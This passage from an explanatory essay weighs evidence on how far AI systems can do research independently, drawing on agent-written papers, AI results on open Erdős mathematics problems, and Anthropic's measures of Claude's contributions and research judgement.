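Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a lack of judgement and of creative problem solving. Some of their coauthors disagree and think the agents reasoned badly or stuck to an early view. The logs are compatible with any of these explanations. A researcher who rejects a good idea after a weak experiment may have plenty of imagination but misjudge what the experiment can show.

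Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the answers and may also have preferred their own approach. The instructions required a paper, so the agents could not just report that they had found nothing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the main researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. However, they published the reviews and tested a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a different scaffold on the question about changed data. It found better data but made many of the same mistakes, and used its whole budget in just over two days.

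### Proofs that need ideas

Having a score doesn't always remove the need for ideas. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a complete proof and rejects everything else, so its final result doesn't show whether one failed attempt was closer than another. A system can have Lean check each step, but it has to come up with the steps first.

By August 2026, OpenAI had announced that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement in the Lean proofs matched the original problem, and to judge whether the result mattered. None of the ten solutions had been peer reviewed.

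Checking a proof also doesn't show whether it is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that the model had found existing solutions he hadn't known about.

Choosing what to ask may have been part of the skill in Astra's case. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the barrier to a result is often just asking the right question and letting the model work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that the publicly available Claude Fable reproduced about half of Astra's results within 24 hours, without internet access. But Alpöge already knew which problems an AI system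 could solve. If a model could solve only ten of 500 problems, for example, someone who knew which ten would avoid 490 failed attempts.

A fixed set of problems is a fairer test because it counts failures too. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a set of 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Bloom selected them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. Each system gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five systems tested, solved two problems (3%).

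By late October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI (2026), the research organisation that runs the test. That count includes solutions from people, AI systems or both working together, so it doesn't show how many of the 17 an AI system could have solved alone. Still, it suggests that a single attempt on a small budget underestimates what people and AI systems can do with more time.

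Solutions to even two of these problems are hard to explain as recall, since nobody had published a solution before the models' training data ended. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) states that AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics by July 2026. So AI systems can now produce important new ideas.

People chose the questions in all these cases. Epoch AI relied on mathematicians to judge how significant its problems were, and Bloom chose the Erdős problems. Erdős was famous for posing good problems as well as solving them, but none of these tests involved an AI system posing one. eWeek also reports the view of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice problems, unlike cancer research and most real decisions.

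### How much of the work do people still steer?

Anthropic, which sells Claude, has published several self-reported measures of how much Claude contributes to its own development. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI made them 4 times as productive.

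Anthropic itself thinks the last two figures overstate progress, because lines of code measure only quantity and people often overestimate how much AI speeds them up. None of the three figures shows who had the ideas, since an engineer can think of an experiment and ask Claude to write all the code for it.

Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had chosen a next step that turned out to be a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to each of those points and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the person's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

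Selecting moments when the person had made a poor choice favours the model, as almost any other suggestion might have been better. Anthropic therefore repeated the test on 127 moments when the person's choice had been strong. The models won only about 20% of those. If *q* is the share of decisions that are detours, and both results apply generally, the model would make the better choice in

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

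of all decisions. This reaches one half only when *q* is about 0.68. The model would therefore beat these researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their decisions were mistakes. The test does show progress over five months, since the moments were the same for each model, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

How much this matters depends on how much time judgement takes. If people still do a share *h* of the work at their old speed, and AI makes the rest *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes

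1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, originally a rule about computers. Suppose that AI makes everything except choosing directions and judging results 50 times as fast. If those two tasks take up 10% of the original work, research as a whole becomes 8.5 times as fast. If they take up 30%, it becomes only 3.2 times as fast. Even if the rest took no time at all, the limits would be 10 and 3.3.

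In an early sign of this effect, Anthropic reports that Claude now writes code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck. Kirgis and colleagues also mention a 2026 report on the economics of recursive self-improvement by Cunningham and others at the Elasticity Institute. Their report separately considers what happens if AI speeds up only a narrow range of research tasks, and calls for more data on where AI still falls short of human researchers. The two rejected papers and 256 selected moments provide a small first set of such data.

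### Is judgement the last human part, or the next skill to learn?

Anthropic uses the term "research taste" for the ability to pick important problems, tell reliable results from unreliable ones and recognise when to give up on an approach. It says people are still better at this than AI systems. Some researchers think people will stay better for a long time, while others expect AI systems to learn this skill through training, as they have learned others.

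The main reason to expect a lasting gap is that training needs feedback. A model can practise speeding up code thousands of times because a computer can score each attempt within minutes. It may take years to learn whether a research problem was a good choice, and people may still disagree then. Anthropic thinks it possible but unlikely that more data and computing power will never produce this kind of judgement.

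Training a model on a reward can narrow its range of ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward a model for ideas that did well in experiments. The average idea improved but the best one didn't, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out. Yue and colleagues had found a similar narrowing in mathematics. This is a serious weakness in research, where one excellent idea can be worth more than a hundred decent ones.

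On the other side, Anthropic points out that AI systems once failed at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, and then became good at both. Research taste may follow the same course. The company also argues that great insights matter less than people think. Ideas like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appear years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

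The reviews in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment suggest a possible training signal. If an AI reviewer can recognise weak research, developers could reward a model for work the reviewer accepts. But both the agents' papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. In the 2024 study of research ideas, the best AI judge agreed with the experts' ranking only 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time, so there was little agreement for a model to learn from.

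Training seems likely to improve decisions within a project, such as whether to drop an approach or run a larger experiment, because the result of each decision is often known within days and every research session adds another example. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest training a model to forecast whether a method will work before anyone tries it, which would give ideas a rough score.

Choosing a project is harder, because predicting that a method will work doesn't show that the problem is worth solving. A model could learn to imitate the choices of good researchers, but those choices reflect what people thought important at the time, so the model, like OMNI's judge of interesting tasks, could miss the value of a problem that nobody cares about yet.
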